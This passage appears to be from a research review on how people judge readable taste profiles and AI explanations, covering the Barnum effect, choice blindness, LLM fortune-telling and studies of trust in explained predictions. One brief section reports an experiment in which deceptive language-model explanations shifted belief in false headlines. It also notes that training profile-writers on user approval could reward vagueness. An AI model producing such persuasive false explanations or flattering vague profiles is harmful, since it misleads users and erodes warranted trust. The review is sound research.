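In a second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less closely than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons can draw attention to poor criteria, which people then use to choose. People may start to give more weight to reasons that are easy to put into words.

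Whether these preferences got worse is debatable. A student who likes a sweeter jam than the experts do hasn't made a mistake. Experts have a better claim to judge courses, because students may not know what they will get out of a class until they have taken it. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a change of attitude after giving reasons is not harmful in itself, and that the new attitude might be better informed. They argue that the change can still do harm, because people left to themselves often form preferences that suit them well.

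Even a harmless change would complicate the evidence on profiles. After every choice, participants in the film experiment's feedback groups reviewed three statements such as "You love action intensity." Someone who has just agreed that they like humor may look for humor in the next pair of films. Their choices would then be easier to predict from the ten dimensions, and the profile would partly describe a taste that the procedure had encouraged.

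One could check this by comparing the same model, fitted without feedback, between the groups that reviewed statements and the group that only made choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't report the figures needed to do this. Participants in the study by Morris and colleagues may have changed too. Making a hundred similar choices, with an instruction to notice how they were choosing, could have encouraged them to use simple rules that are easy to report afterwards.

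### Which preferences people can vouch for

People can vouch best for broad statements about attributes they deliberately compared. If someone says that size decided their choice of home and that traffic hardly mattered, the results of Morris and colleagues give good reason to believe them. The same should hold, though less certainly, for someone who agrees that they choose films for action and don't care about historical authenticity.

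People's accounts of their own preferences are less reliable on the exact trade-offs that decide close choices, and they would be unlikely to notice if a profile were slightly wrong about those trade-offs. They might do better if the system showed them two specific options and had them say which one they would choose.

People are also unlikely to notice that a profile leaves out an influence they wouldn't think of as a reason. Someone who rated the rightmost stockings best would probably not have complained that their profile didn't mention position. A person's endorsement can therefore support the statements in a profile, but it is little evidence that those statements cover everything that drives the person's choices.

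People probably report their moral priorities less accurately than their tastes in films. Morris and colleagues suggest that people may prefer not to know which social biases affect their choices, or may know and not want to say. Their experiments covered only choices of homes and films, so the high correlations are not direct evidence that people are right when they agree that they "prioritize moral integrity".

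## How readily do people accept a description that is false or fits anyone?

People can often confirm broad statements about their own tastes, but some of these statements are true of almost anyone. Psychologists call the tendency to accept such statements as a description of oneself the "Barnum effect", after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, who aimed to have a little something for everybody. In two more recent experiments, participants saw computer output that had nothing to do with them, and many rated it as fairly accurate. Neither experiment included genuine output for comparison, so they show that people will accept a worthless description, but not whether they would have rated a good one higher.

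### One personality sketch for 39 students

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes a demonstration in Forer's introductory psychology class. The 39 students filled in a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions, and a week later each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Forer used a quiz that day as a reason to seat them apart, so nobody noticed that the sketches were identical. He had taken most of the 13 statements from an astrology book sold at newsstands.

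The students rated how well the sketch revealed their personality, from 0 to 5. The average was 4.3, and 34 of them gave it a 4 or a 5. They also marked each statement as true, false or uncertain, and here they were more selective:

| Statement (shortened) | True | False | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| You tend to be critical of yourself | 38 | 0 | 1 |
| You sometimes seriously doubt your decisions | 38 | 0 | 1 |
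| You prefer some change and variety | 37 | 1 | 1 |
| You have a great deal of unused capacity | 23 | 1 | 15 |
| Your sexual adjustment has presented problems | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| Some of your aspirations are pretty unrealistic | 12 | 9 | 18 |

Forer called the popular statements "universally valid", meaning that they are true of the individual but also of nearly everyone else, like having two eyes. He thought people differ mainly in how strong each trait is, and seldom in whether they have it, so a description without quantities leaves out what makes them individuals. Preference models similarly give everyone a weight for humor, and their predictions depend on its size.

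Forer thought the students wrongly credited the questionnaire for the sketch. All but one rated the questionnaire 4 or 5 as a way of revealing personality. Students who accepted more statements rated the sketch higher, but their ratings of the questionnaire were unrelated to how many statements they accepted. One student accepted only five of the 13 and gave the sketch a 2, yet gave the questionnaire a 4. Forer concluded that overall verdicts mislead more than judgements of single statements. The study of statements inferred from emails found the same pattern. Its participants judged the system overall much more favourably than its individual statements.

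### More approval, less information

A small invented example shows why approval can reward vagueness. Suppose half of a film service's users choose a comedy over a drama 80% of the time, and the other half choose the drama 80% of the time. The service guesses each user's group from a few choices and gets it right for 75% of them. It could show one of two profiles:

- **Vague:** "You enjoy a good laugh, though sometimes you are in the mood for something more serious."
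- **Specific:** "You usually pick a comedy over a drama" (or the reverse, depending on the guess).

Suppose also that 95% of users agree with the vague profile, and that everyone judges the specific one correctly. Then 75% endorse the specific profile. Its predictions are right for 80% of choices when the guess about the user is right and for 20% when it is wrong, so its overall accuracy is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%. The vague profile fits both groups, so anyone predicting from it would do no better than chance.

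| | Vague profile | Specific profile |
|---|---|---|
| Users who endorse their own profile | 95% | 75% |
| Users who endorse a random user's profile | 95% | 50% |
| Choices predicted correctly | 50% | 65% |

A company that chose between a vague profile and a specific one by asking which users liked better would keep the vague one. It could avoid this by also showing users a profile written about a stranger, because only specific profiles get lower approval when they describe someone else.

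Information theory gives an upper limit on what a person's agreement can reveal. If a share p of people agree with a statement, a single answer carries at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits,

where one bit is the information in an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A statement that splits people in half reaches the full bit. For the statement about self-criticism, which 38 of 39 students accepted, the limit is about 0.17 bits.

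Each phrase in a profile made of named dimensions stands for a range of weights, so it has more content than a description that fits anyone. But a reader who sees "You like humor intensity" without knowing the range can only judge whether they like funny films, and most people do.

### What makes people more accepting

By 1985, dozens of studies had repeated Forer's demonstration with variations. *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviewed them and found good evidence that two conditions raise acceptance, but much less evidence for a third that one might expect to matter.

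People tend to rate a description as more accurate when they believe it was written for them. In a 1972 experiment, some participants were told that a general sketch had been written specifically for them, and others that it was generally true of people. The first group rated the same sketch as a more accurate description of themselves. Several later studies found the same effect, and most of those that found no significant difference still leaned in that direction. Any page headed "Your taste profile" presumably seems somewhat more accurate for this reason. But this effect can't explain why participants in the film experiment preferred one profile to another, because both profiles were supposed to be theirs.

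People also accepted flattering sketches more readily than unflattering ones in nearly all the studies that varied how favorable the sketch was. The difference was clearest among people with a strong need for approval, since they were also less willing than others to accept unflattering text. But as some of the researchers pointed out, these results are hard to interpret because changing a statement from unfavorable to favorable also changes how many people it is true of. If most people are fairly considerate, "you are considerate" should get more agreement than "you are selfish" even from readers who are unaffected by flattery.

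The authority of the source made little difference to how people rated a description. In one study, students tested a friend, admitted that they were inexperienced, and handed over a standard sketch. The friends rated it 4.05 on average, compared with 4.38 in an earlier experiment in which a psychologist delivered it. In another study, the average rating was 4.6 whether people thought a graduate student or a clinical psychologist had interpreted their test. According to Dickson and Kelly, however, people accept unfavorable text more readily from someone of high status.

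In one of the studies they count as finding no effect, participants rated the sketch 3.48 when they believed a psychologist or a computer had analysed their test, and 2.37 when they believed a fellow student had. With 29 people in each group, a gap of 1.1 points should have been significant unless the scale was unusually long, so the figures or the verdict of no effect may be wrong. Computers had no clear advantage over human experts. Two experiments compared computer printouts with handwritten sketches and found no significant difference, even though one of them used unfavorable text, where a computer's prestige should have helped most.

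Dickson and Kelly note that clients' praise may encourage psychologists to write vague, general reports, because clients praise such reports more than accurate and specific ones. Training a language model to write profiles using users' ratings could encourage vagueness in the same way.

### Investment forecasts that ignored the investor

Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, ran a modern version using predictions of behavior. Their 238 participants, recruited online, gave their date, hour and place of birth, took a short personality test, and played an investment game, dividing $10,000 of pretend money among three levels of risk over ten rounds. The researchers promised them personal forecasts of their future investing from three sources: astrology, their personality type, and an AI model that had analysed their play.

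In fact the researchers had written the forecasts beforehand. A random half of the participants read that they invest rationally, have a good grasp of their emotions and can expect above-average returns. The other half read that they are impulsive and can expect below-average returns. Participants then rated how valid, personal, reliable and useful each forecast was on seven-point scales.

The researchers report that people generally found the forecasts convincing, but this was true only of the positive ones. The AI forecast scored 5.10 for validity in the regression's reference case, a woman with a bachelor's degree and average scores on the other measures who received the positive version. The negative version scored 1.19 points lower, at about 3.9, just under the middle of the scale. Participants rated the AI forecast 0.23 points higher for how personal it felt than for validity, although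 nothing in the text came from them, and 0.91 points lower for reliability than for validity.

We can't tell from this how gullible the participants were. The forecasts carried no information about the individual, but they could still be true. Some participants who read that they invest calmly presumably do, and they had just watched themselves invest for ten rounds. The gap between the two versions is ambiguous in the same way as the older work on flattery, because the positive text may have been true of more people. A further group given forecasts based on their real play would have shown whether participants rate informative forecasts higher.

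The study's main claim is that belief in AI predictions resembles belief in astrology. People who rated the astrological forecast highly tended to rate the AI forecast highly too, even after adjustment for many other characteristics. But the texts were very similar. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), a thesis that includes the study, prints an example of each. One opens with the Moon and Saturn and the other with "clicks, likes, and digital whispers", but they continue in almost exactly the same words. A participant who thought those shared sentences fitted would have rated all three forecasts highly, whether or not they believed in astrology.

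A separate questionnaire on paranormal beliefs gives better support. People who scored one standard deviation higher on it rated the validity of the AI forecast about 0.4 points higher. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on attitude to AI rated it about 0.35 points higher. The source also made some difference, as the astrological forecast was rated 0.66 points lower than the AI one. The forecast from a personality test was rated as highly as the AI forecast, so participants seem to have doubted astrology more than they deferred to AI.

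Analytical thinkers were not detectably more skeptical of the AI forecast. Participants who did better on trick questions and enjoyed hard thinking rated its validity slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### A mood meter that moved at random

People can place undeserved trust in a gauge as well as in written forecasts. In *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2017), 12 people wrote about three events that had affected them emotionally in the past three days. They read that a gauge beside the text showed an algorithm's assessment of how positive or negative their writing was. But the gauge moved at random after each word of more than four letters, with a slight bias in one direction, so that it drifted slowly towards positive or negative.

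The participants' median rating of its accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate", and nearly twice as many called it accurate as inaccurate. This is less surprising given that if someone's week was mostly good or mostly bad, a needle that drifts at random to one side will end up on the right side about half the time. The sample was also only 12 people, four of whom the researchers knew and used to refine the system, so the rating is weak evidence of how common such trust is, and the participants' comments are more useful.

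Several participants tested the meter as they wrote. One typed "father" and "trust", saw the needle rise each time, and concluded that the algorithm associated these words with good things. Springer and colleagues report that this person was convinced the meter was wrong, yet still described it as doing what they expected. Others excused its errors. One said they had not given it enough to work with, and another thought it rather accurate because two of their three events had been positive. Three suspected that it could detect how they really felt, beyond what they had written. One of the three had written mostly about minor troubles and some pleasant things during a hard week. This person thought the text deserved a nearly neutral reading, but took the meter's very negative reading as a sign of their true mood.

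This last way of reasoning makes it almost impossible to notice when a system is wrong, because people take a meter reading that matches what they wrote as accurate and any mismatch as insight. The same could happen with a taste profile. A viewer whose profile unexpectedly lists a love of family films may decide that the system has found something they had missed. Sometimes that will be true, so the viewer needs to check the profile against evidence from their choices.

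The meter showed only a needle, with no description in which people could recognise themselves, yet some people believed it. Undeserved trust is therefore not limited to readable text. To test whether text attracts more of it, an experiment would have to present the same worthless inference both in words and as a number.

People may hesitate to correct even a profile they can read. In *Can an algorithm know the "real you"?* (2015), Jeffrey Warshaw and colleagues studied reactions to KnowMe, a working system that inferred people's personality and values from their own posts. According to *You Are What You Post*, a Good Times newspaper article about the study, 18 volunteers from a business in the San Francisco Bay Area saw profiles generated from their Facebook or Twitter text before being interviewed. KnowMe correlated their word choice with established personality surveys and described them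 in a short paragraph.

Springer and colleagues describe a study of KnowMe, a system that wrote a paragraph about each participant. One of the KnowMe researchers also worked on the mood meter. Participants found the paragraph's accuracy "eerie" given how little text the system had, and some thought it more credible than their own account of themselves. They could correct it, but they hesitated to do so even where they disagreed with it or thought it showed them in a bad light. KnowMe's inferences were genuine, so some deference may have been reasonable, though interviews can't establish how accurate the paragraphs were. The hesitation suggests that users of a service with an editable profile don't necessarily accept the entries they leave in place.

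### Defending a choice one didn't make

A reader asked to confirm a profile may also fail to notice that it contradicts a choice they just made. The evidence comes from experiments on "choice blindness", the failure to notice that the outcome of a choice differs from what one chose. The psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues introduced the term in 2005, in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it.

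Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some of their reasons could not have applied to their original choice. One man said he had picked the woman because he liked earrings, but the woman he had originally picked wore none.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* because faces are hard to describe and little depended on the choice between them. People marked on a paper form how far they agreed with statements about moral principles or current controversies. When they turned the page, a concealed strip replaced two of the statements with their opposites, so their original marks now expressed the opposite view. The experimenter then asked them to read out some of their answers and explain them. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one of the two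 reversals, and many argued coherently for the position they had just rejected.

Some people who stayed silent may have noticed something odd but assumed they had misread the statement, or they may not have wanted to make a fuss. Others who accepted a reversed answer on a difficult question may have had no firm opinion to begin with. The lack of a firm opinion would still be a problem for a profile of moral priorities, which presents such answers as settled traits.

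Choice blindness suggests that some participants in the experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues would have left a wrong guess about their tastes uncorrected on the feedback page. Researchers could test this directly by reversing a few of the statements, so that someone who had just picked the action film reads that they aren't into action, and counting how many people object. The result would show how reliably an affirmation on that page indicates that a statement is accurate. Researchers could run the same test on the final chart by swapping two of its bars.

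### Fortune-telling with language models

Outside the laboratory, people ask language models for descriptions and predictions that are unlikely to be accurate except by luck. In China, many users give a chatbot their date and place of birth and ask it to read their fortune. Three studies from 2026 document this practice among people who chose to use chatbots this way, so they can suggest why a reading convinces someone but not how often readings convince people in general.

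*Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,045 posts from the social networks RedNote and Weibo. The most common topics were romance and careers. About 61% of the posts were positive about using the models for fortunetelling, and only 6% were explicitly negative. These figures are weak evidence of how many users were satisfied, since a person whose reading was obviously wrong has less reason to post it. The researchers also took the top search results from RedNote, which may favor popular posts, and counted jokes about chatbots replacing fortune-tellers as positive.

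In interviews with 20 users, the same researchers found that people wanted emotional support more than accurate predictions, and that the readings rarely changed their decisions. Someone can therefore be pleased with a reading without believing it. Some people who rate an agreeable profile highly may also like it without believing it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Divination by Prompt*, analysed more than 23,000 posts and comments from RedNote and interviewed 32 users and professional diviners. Among commenters who took a clear position, more thought the divination readings worked than thought they didn't. They often called a reading accurate because it fitted their life so far, or because a later event seemed to confirm it. A general text can easily meet both standards when the reader has a whole life to search for a match.

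Some people check the fortunes AI models give them by repeating the question or asking several models. But *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It* (Ling, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews with 22 regular users and 1,842 community posts, found that people often repeat a query with slight changes until the answer matches their expectations. This makes an eventual match likely even if readings fit only by chance. If each reading has an independent 30% chance of fitting, the probability that at least one of four fits is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%.

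A button that regenerates a taste profile would produce high ratings in the same way, but it might also make the profile more accurate. Picking the most agreeable forecast adds no information because nobody knows their future, whereas people know something about their taste in films. A user who rejects three profiles and keeps the fourth may therefore have picked a better one. Only testing its predictions could show whether the user picked the most accurate profile or the most pleasant one.

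### What people can tell apart when someone asks them

These findings can make people seem more credulous than they are. Dickson and Kelly object to the common assumption in the literature that anyone who accepts a Barnum statement lacks insight. People accept many of these statements because they are true and because the experiment offers no alternative to compare them with. Forer's students also largely accepted statements because they were true. Almost all agreed that they criticise themselves, but fewer than a third agreed that their aspirations were unrealistic.

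When researchers ask about uniqueness separately from accuracy, many people recognise that a general sketch is not specific to them. In a 1977 study, students rated such a sketch as accurate but not unique to them, and realised that it would fit their classmates just as well. A 1984 study compared a general sketch that contained nothing specific to the participant, a real profile from a personality inventory, and the same profile with the scores inverted. Participants rated the general sketch as the most accurate and the least individual.

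The evidence on spontaneous judgements is less favorable. In several other studies, people rated a general sketch presented as their own as truer of themselves than of people in general. Dickson and Kelly suggest that people may distinguish between a description that is accurate and one that is unique to them only when a question prompts them to. A service could easily prompt users, for example by asking whether a profile describes them better than it describes their friends.

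People can also pick out their own profile when they have a real alternative, as the Deezer listeners did when they rated their own profiles above strangers'. In experiments from 1979, final-year and graduate students reliably chose their actual personality profile over its inverse. Second-year students did not in a first test with 17 people but did in a second, which suggests that the first sample was too small to detect a weak ability. They were better at recognising their results from an aptitude test than their personality scores.

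An inverted profile is wrong about everything, however, so a reader can reject it after spotting one obvious mistake. A profile fitted to 20 film choices is more likely to be wrong about only one or two dimensions, and none of these experiments tested whether people notice so few errors.

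## Do readable explanations make people trust predictions more than they should?

Readable explanations often make people trust predictions too much. When a system gives reasons for its advice, people tend to accept more of the advice, including the part that is wrong. But people who could see a model's weights followed its ordinary predictions no more closely than people who couldn't, although they were worse at correcting its biggest mistakes. Nearly all the evidence comes from tasks with a right answer, such as pricing a flat, where people lack the inside knowledge they have of their own tastes.

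An explanation can also increase trust without making it excessive. Some people distrust an accurate recommender because they can't see how it works. If an explanation leads them to trust it more, their trust better matches its accuracy.

### A recommender that people trusted too little

Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) found in *Making sense of recommendations* that an algorithm predicted which jokes people would find funny better than strangers, friends or family did. According to *It's No Joke*, a blog post that quotes a Forbes article about the research, the study used 33 jokes and its participants included 75 pairs of people, some of them spouses or close friends.

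People were still reluctant to rely on the algorithm, partly because they believed that the way a human makes recommendations is easier to understand. In a further experiment, people who read a fuller account of how the algorithm works found it easier to understand and were more willing to use it. The belief that human recommenders are easier to understand may be wrong, since someone who picks a joke for a friend may know as little about their own reasons as the shoppers who chose between identical stockings.

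The extra trust was deserved in this case because the algorithm was better. But an explanation of how an algorithm works doesn't show how often it is right, so the same text might have raised trust just as much in a poor algorithm of the same kind.

Explanations that make no sense to people can make them trust predictions less than they should. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, had people use an image classifier and varied whether its explanations were meaningful to humans. People who saw the less meaningful explanations significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, regardless of the accuracy they had observed while using it. If a film service accurately explained its choices by pointing to a few of the 4,096 numbers in an embedding, viewers would probably think the choices were worse than they were. They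 would then trust an equally accurate readable profile more, partly because they trusted the opaque one too little.

### Selling a book or helping someone judge it

An explanation can make people want an item, or it can help them work out whether they will like it. In *Explaining Recommendations* (2005), Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney distinguished these effects by asking people to rate a recommended book twice, once from the explanation alone and again after examining the book. If the first rating is usually higher, the explanation oversells the book.

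Suppose a reader rates three books 4, 4 and 5 after reading only the explanations, then 4, 2 and 3 after examining the books themselves. The explanations led the reader to overrate the books by 1.3 points on average. An average gap of zero wouldn't be enough to show that the explanations are accurate, because overrating one book and underrating another cancel out. The two sets of ratings should also be correlated.

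Bilgic and Mooney found that people overestimated how much they would like a book after seeing how similar readers had rated it. People's estimates were better when the explanation listed keywords from the book or showed which of their own earlier ratings had most influenced the recommendation.

Bilgic and Mooney's result concerns taste, and it favors readable reasons because keywords are the closest thing here to a profile in words. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) object in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that Bilgic and Mooney did not compare their explanations with anything simpler, such as the title alone or the system's confidence. Keywords may have helped because they described the book, in which case a publisher's blurb might have worked just as well.

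### People who saw the weights missed the odd flat

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the most thorough test of visible weights. In four pre-registered experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model that was linear, like the preference models fitted to film choices. Everyone in an experiment saw the same flats and predictions, but some participants also saw the model's weights, while others saw a black box with the weights hidden. In most of the experiments, the model used either two features or eight.

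The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and did not use the number of bedrooms. So when the researchers invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model valued it at about $700,000 more than the same flat with one bathroom. Someone who can read the weight on bathrooms should be able to see easily that this valuation is absurd.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model to help them. The others practised on ten flats and then priced twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the real one, and gave their own estimate. People who saw the two weights were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they had evidently understood it. They were also slightly more confident that it was right than people who had the eight-feature black box, by 0.25 points on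 a five-point scale.

Despite this confidence, their estimates for ordinary flats were no closer to the model's than those of the black-box group. Following the model more closely would have helped, since it was more accurate than they were. A questionnaire alone would have suggested, after this first experiment, that readable weights raise trust. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, again found no difference in how closely people followed the model, and no clear difference in confidence either.

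On the flat with three bathrooms, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't. The researchers suspect that the figures on the screen distracted people, so fewer of them noticed the strange layout. They also think that people with the black box were influenced by their own earlier guesses. These people wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the layout, so they guessed a lower price, and they could see that guess when they made their final estimate.

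In the third experiment, about 1,000 participants priced all the flats before they heard of any model. This let the researchers measure the "weight of advice", which is the share of the distance towards the advice that someone moves:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

A person who first estimates $900,000, sees a prediction of $1,300,000 and settles on $1,100,000 has moved halfway to the prediction and scores 0.5. People who saw the two weights scored no higher than people with the eight-feature black box. The problem with unusual flats also disappeared, perhaps because people had already looked at each flat carefully.

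The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the attention explanation. Half saw a warning that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights did worse on these flats, as before, but with it there was no significant difference. So the visible weights seem to have affected people more by distracting them from the flat than by persuading them. A bar chart of ten labelled tastes could similarly distract a viewer from something unusual about tonight's film, although nobody seems to have tested this.

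The most relevant finding for taste profiles is in a footnote. In a pilot for the third experiment, people priced each new flat before seeing the model's prediction for it. Those who had seen the model's two weights on earlier flats gave first estimates closer to its predictions. The researchers suspect they had learned the weights and begun to use them.

When people do this with flats, they are learning. If readers of a taste profile did the same, they would make the profile more accurate even though the system had learned nothing more about them.

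### Reasons that make wrong advice more acceptable

Weights describe a whole model, but most explanations people see are about a single piece of advice. Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online to test explanations of this second kind, though not all of them passed the screening. The tasks were to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive and to answer logic questions from the American law-school entrance test.

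In earlier studies the AI had been much more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made them follow its advice more often would have seemed to help. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people are. For the reviews, it was right 84% of the time. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer and were told after each item whether they were right. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

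On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Seeing the AI's recommendation and its confidence raised their accuracy to 89%, which was also better than the AI alone. Highlighting the words behind the recommendation made little difference, with accuracy at 88%. For both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer improved people's accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong.

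Readable explanations can make people much worse at catching the AI's errors without changing their overall accuracy. If the AI is right 84% of the time, a 1-point gain in people's accuracy on the items it gets right offsets a loss of about 5 points on the items it gets wrong, because 0.84 × 1 ≈ 0.16 × 5.

Persuasive reasons do more harm when the model has little data about the person, as with a new profile. At 60% accuracy, which is typical of a model fitted to 20 film choices, the same two effects would cause a net loss of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 points.

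Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could get these reviews right without help, and Bansal and colleagues think that participants who saw the AI fail on easy items may have learned to rely on it less. Explanations might also help people catch wrong predictions about their own tastes, if those mistakes are as easy to spot.

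People also gave explanations more credit than the results justified. In one design, people saw expert-written explanations, plus the case for the second-best answer when the AI was unsure. On the logic questions, 63% of them called the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The film profiles that people liked more also did not lead to measurably better results.

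### Explanations with nothing in them

If any reason makes people trust a prediction more, an empty one should too. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) took this idea from a well-known experiment at a library copying machine. When a stranger made a small request to go first, people agreed 60% of the time if they heard no reason, 94% if they heard a real reason, and 93% if they heard the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

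Eiband and colleagues built a mock-up of a diet app and divided 30 people into three groups of ten. The participants planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and whose least favorite food was salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. One group got no explanations. Another got empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third got explanations of how the app would use her details and how certain it was.

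| People out of 10 who … | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Surprisingly, the second row shows that more people felt they understood the algorithm after reading nothing about it than after reading a real account, though a difference of two people in ten could easily be luck. Even the contrast in the last row is uncertain, because with groups this small, a split at least as extreme as 0 and 4 would come up by chance about 9% of the time.

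The supposedly empty text also contained a promise that the recommended meal would bring the best result, since the algorithm had calculated it. The four people who chose the salad after reading this said they wanted the best result for the mother. The group without explanations presumably saw no such promise, so the promise may have changed the four people's minds more than the word "since" did.

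Still, the study is unusual because it set an algorithm's advice against a preference that participants knew about. No participant overrode the mother's dislike of salad until the app gave a reason. But the participants were choosing for somebody else, and people may defend their own dislikes more firmly.

Another experiment found the opposite. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge, with help from an AI, whether Eurovision songs had been winners or losers (*My, my, how can I resist you?*). Some got "bogus" explanations, which sound plausible but don't reflect how the AI reached its answer. These people were less likely to follow the AI than those who got no explanation, and participants generally stuck to their intuition. People who have feelings about a song may read an explanation critically and find something to disagree with. Readers of a taste profile could do the same.

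### What language models add

Language models can produce a fluent reason for any answer, including a wrong one. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well readers can judge answers from such explanations in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered the multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered the trivia questions.

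The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer, which users don't normally see. They scored both by how often a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%, and people who read the explanations scored about 59% to 60%. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about the models' mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

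In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations of three lengths, each in confident, hesitant and unsure versions. The longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest.

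Steyvers and colleagues also found that people overestimated how often the models answered multiple-choice questions correctly. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers picked questions to cover the range of the models' confidence, and the models got only about half of them right. A reader who expected the models' usual accuracy would therefore have overestimated them. The effect of explanation length doesn't have this problem, because each question appeared with explanations of every length. The models are now old, but the length effect depends on how people read, and there is no obvious reason for that to have changed.

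*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) later reported a similar result from a pre-registered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether correct or incorrect. People relied less on the incorrect ones when the model cited sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

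Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people judge news headlines and found that deceptive explanations from a language model changed beliefs more than honest ones did. The deceptive explanations also strengthened belief in false headlines more than a wrong verdict from the AI with no explanation. People found logically invalid explanations less credible, which reduced the effect. A taste profile rarely contains an argument, so its readers have fewer logical flaws to notice.

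Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. This correlation doesn't show whether the extra trust was deserved. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) examined performance and found that people did not do detectably better with explanations than with the AI's prediction alone.

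### A little control goes a long way

People may also trust a system because they can change what it does. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Participants forecast students' test scores and chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or those of an algorithm they knew was imperfect. Considerably more of them chose the algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, and it made little difference whether they could adjust them a lot or only slightly.

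People who adjust a good algorithm's predictions usually make them worse, but allowing adjustments can still reduce the average error if it leads more people to use the algorithm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the algorithm is off by 10 points on average, people alone by 20, and people who adjust the algorithm by 12. If 30% accept the algorithm when they can't adjust it, the average error across everyone is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17. If 70% accept it when they can, the average falls to 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 20 = 14.4. If the algorithm were less accurate than the people using it, the same feeling of control would do harm by leading more of them to rely on it.

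Having control could also partly explain why participants in the film experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues preferred the profile they had corrected. If a slight adjustment is enough to win people over, 20 rounds of corrections should be enough too. But Dietvorst and colleagues let people change the forecast itself and measured a choice that affected their pay, while the film participants changed a profile and then said which one they preferred.

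People can influence a profile without being able to read it, for example by pressing a thumbs-down button that adjusts opaque weights. If a service replaced its opaque profiles with editable text and users then trusted it more, the service couldn't tell whether the increase came from being able to read the profiles or from being able to edit them.

### When checking is easy, and when people have to do it

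The more discouraging results may come from explanations that are hard to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. When a maze was hard to solve alone but the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check, people followed wrong advice less often. Paying more for correct answers also made them more careful.

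Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation helps people decide only if it lets them verify the answer, and that most explanations don't. Anyone can verify a path drawn through a maze by following it to see whether it hits a wall, but a reader shown highlighted words in a review still has to weigh them against the rest of the text.

A viewer can check only part of a recommendation such as "you will like this film because you love suspense." They can check whether they love suspense, but not whether this film has the sort of suspense they love until they have watched some of it. People may confirm the first part and then trust the second without checking it. A trailer would probably help them more than a longer explanation.

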